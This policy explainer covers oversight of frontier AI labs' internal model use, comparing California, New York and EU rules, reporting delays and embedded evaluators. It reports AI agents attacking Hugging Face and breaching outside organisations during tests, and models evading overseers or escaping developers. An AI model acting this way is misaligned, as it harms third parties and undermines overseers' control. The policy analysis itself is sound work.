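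Other dangerous industries offer precedents for earlier oversight. Kwon and Casper mention that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit detailed plans before they start trials. But inspectors in those industries have a better idea of which readings are dangerous, while nobody has agreed on a dangerous level of research uplift.

### What does the law require?

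By December 2026, California and New York had both passed laws that explicitly cover internal use. Their main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations. The European Union's position is less clear.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
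|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Rules for general-purpose models in effect since August 2025 |
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes | Yes | Probably in part, but lawyers disagree |
| Regular reports on internal risks | Confidential summaries, normally every three months | Confidential summaries, normally every three months | Mainly a general safety framework |
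| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Duty applies before release as well as after |

The Californian law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The framework must also cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally". But developers have to publish a report on a particular model only when they "deploy" it, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. The public may therefore learn nothing about a model that never leaves the company.

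The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments for internal models public, but legislators removed that requirement, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes at its third-quarter pace.

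New York's rules are similar, but a developer that wants to report less often than every three months needs the state's agreement, whereas in California it can choose another "reasonable" schedule itself (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The New York office that receives the summaries may also pass them to other government bodies. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) gives the law's starting date. Penalties are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

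Neither state law defines "extensively" or gives officials a way to verify the summaries independently, as Kwon and Casper point out. If a laboratory worked at ten times its normal pace, it would also make two and a half years' worth of normal progress in the three months between summaries.

The laws also address a different danger from the one in this dispute. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They don't specifically require a company to report its research uplift, its use of chips or its lead over public models. They also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, so the definition wouldn't cover a president who used a laboratory's AI to gain lasting power by legal means.

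*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it "an open question" whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use, which could include AI agents that do a laboratory's research. It exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and a laboratory might claim that its agents qualify, though Kwon and Casper consider the exemption narrow. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires detailed reports on models that go on the market. For a model used only internally, officials would mostly have to rely on the company's general safety framework.

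Even a company willing to disclose how it uses AI internally has no standard format to follow. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes disclosures that developers could include in public documents and reports to regulators.

### How late can outsiders learn of an event?

Two incidents from 2026 show how long outsiders can wait to learn what a laboratory's AI has done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Detailed accounts followed on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that models had breached three outside organisations during its tests, which dated back to April, Anadolu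 Agency reported.

The victim noticed the first attack before the developer knew it was responsible. A legal duty to report would not have helped until the developer found out, because California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident. Neither case clearly meets the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which requires death, injury or other catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk. A company could keep a jump in research speed quiet for much longer than either incident, because there would be no outside victims who might notice something.

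Outside evaluators who work inside a company could shorten the delay. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Earlier that year, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small unauthorised operation but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

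These arrangements depend on the companies' consent. A company can limit what evaluators see or publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's November findings, and it could end the arrangement just when its progress became most worrying. Still, an evaluator who loses access can warn the public by disclosing the loss.

A reader of Kokotajlo's essay proposed that nobody should create an AI system with a transformative ability while most influential people think such a system is very unlikely within a year. Governments could check how close they are to meeting this standard by asking officials for written forecasts and comparing them with what evaluators later find inside the companies.

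### Would policy on adoption matter more?

People who hold the diffusion-first view think AI's effects depend on how people use it, so governments can do more good by helping schools, hospitals and small firms use it well, and by fixing the problems that appear, than by concentrating on unreleased models. In the joint essay, both camps agree that AI's spread through the economy is generally good. Wider use brings benefits now, helps people learn what AI does badly, and lets defenders prepare for cyberattacks.

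The argument about defence is the most persuasive, because it doesn't depend on who is right about laboratories. Good security makes a water company safer whether the attacker is a criminal with an open-weight model, a foreign state or an AI system that has escaped its developer. Chan and colleagues admit that measures of AI research don't show how ready such companies are. A government could therefore know the research uplift at every laboratory without knowing whether its water supply would survive an attack.

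But policy on adoption wouldn't reveal a sudden gain in capability inside a company, and defenders can't prepare for abilities that they don't know exist. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a secret explosion in capability will happen, but they accept much of this argument. They signed the joint essay's calls for independent audits during training, stronger protection for whistleblowers and government experts who can follow the industry. Overseeing internal use would also cost far less than preparing the rest of the economy, because it involves a handful of companies rather than many thousands of organisations. A government that paid for this oversight would still have nearly all its money left for preparing everyone else.
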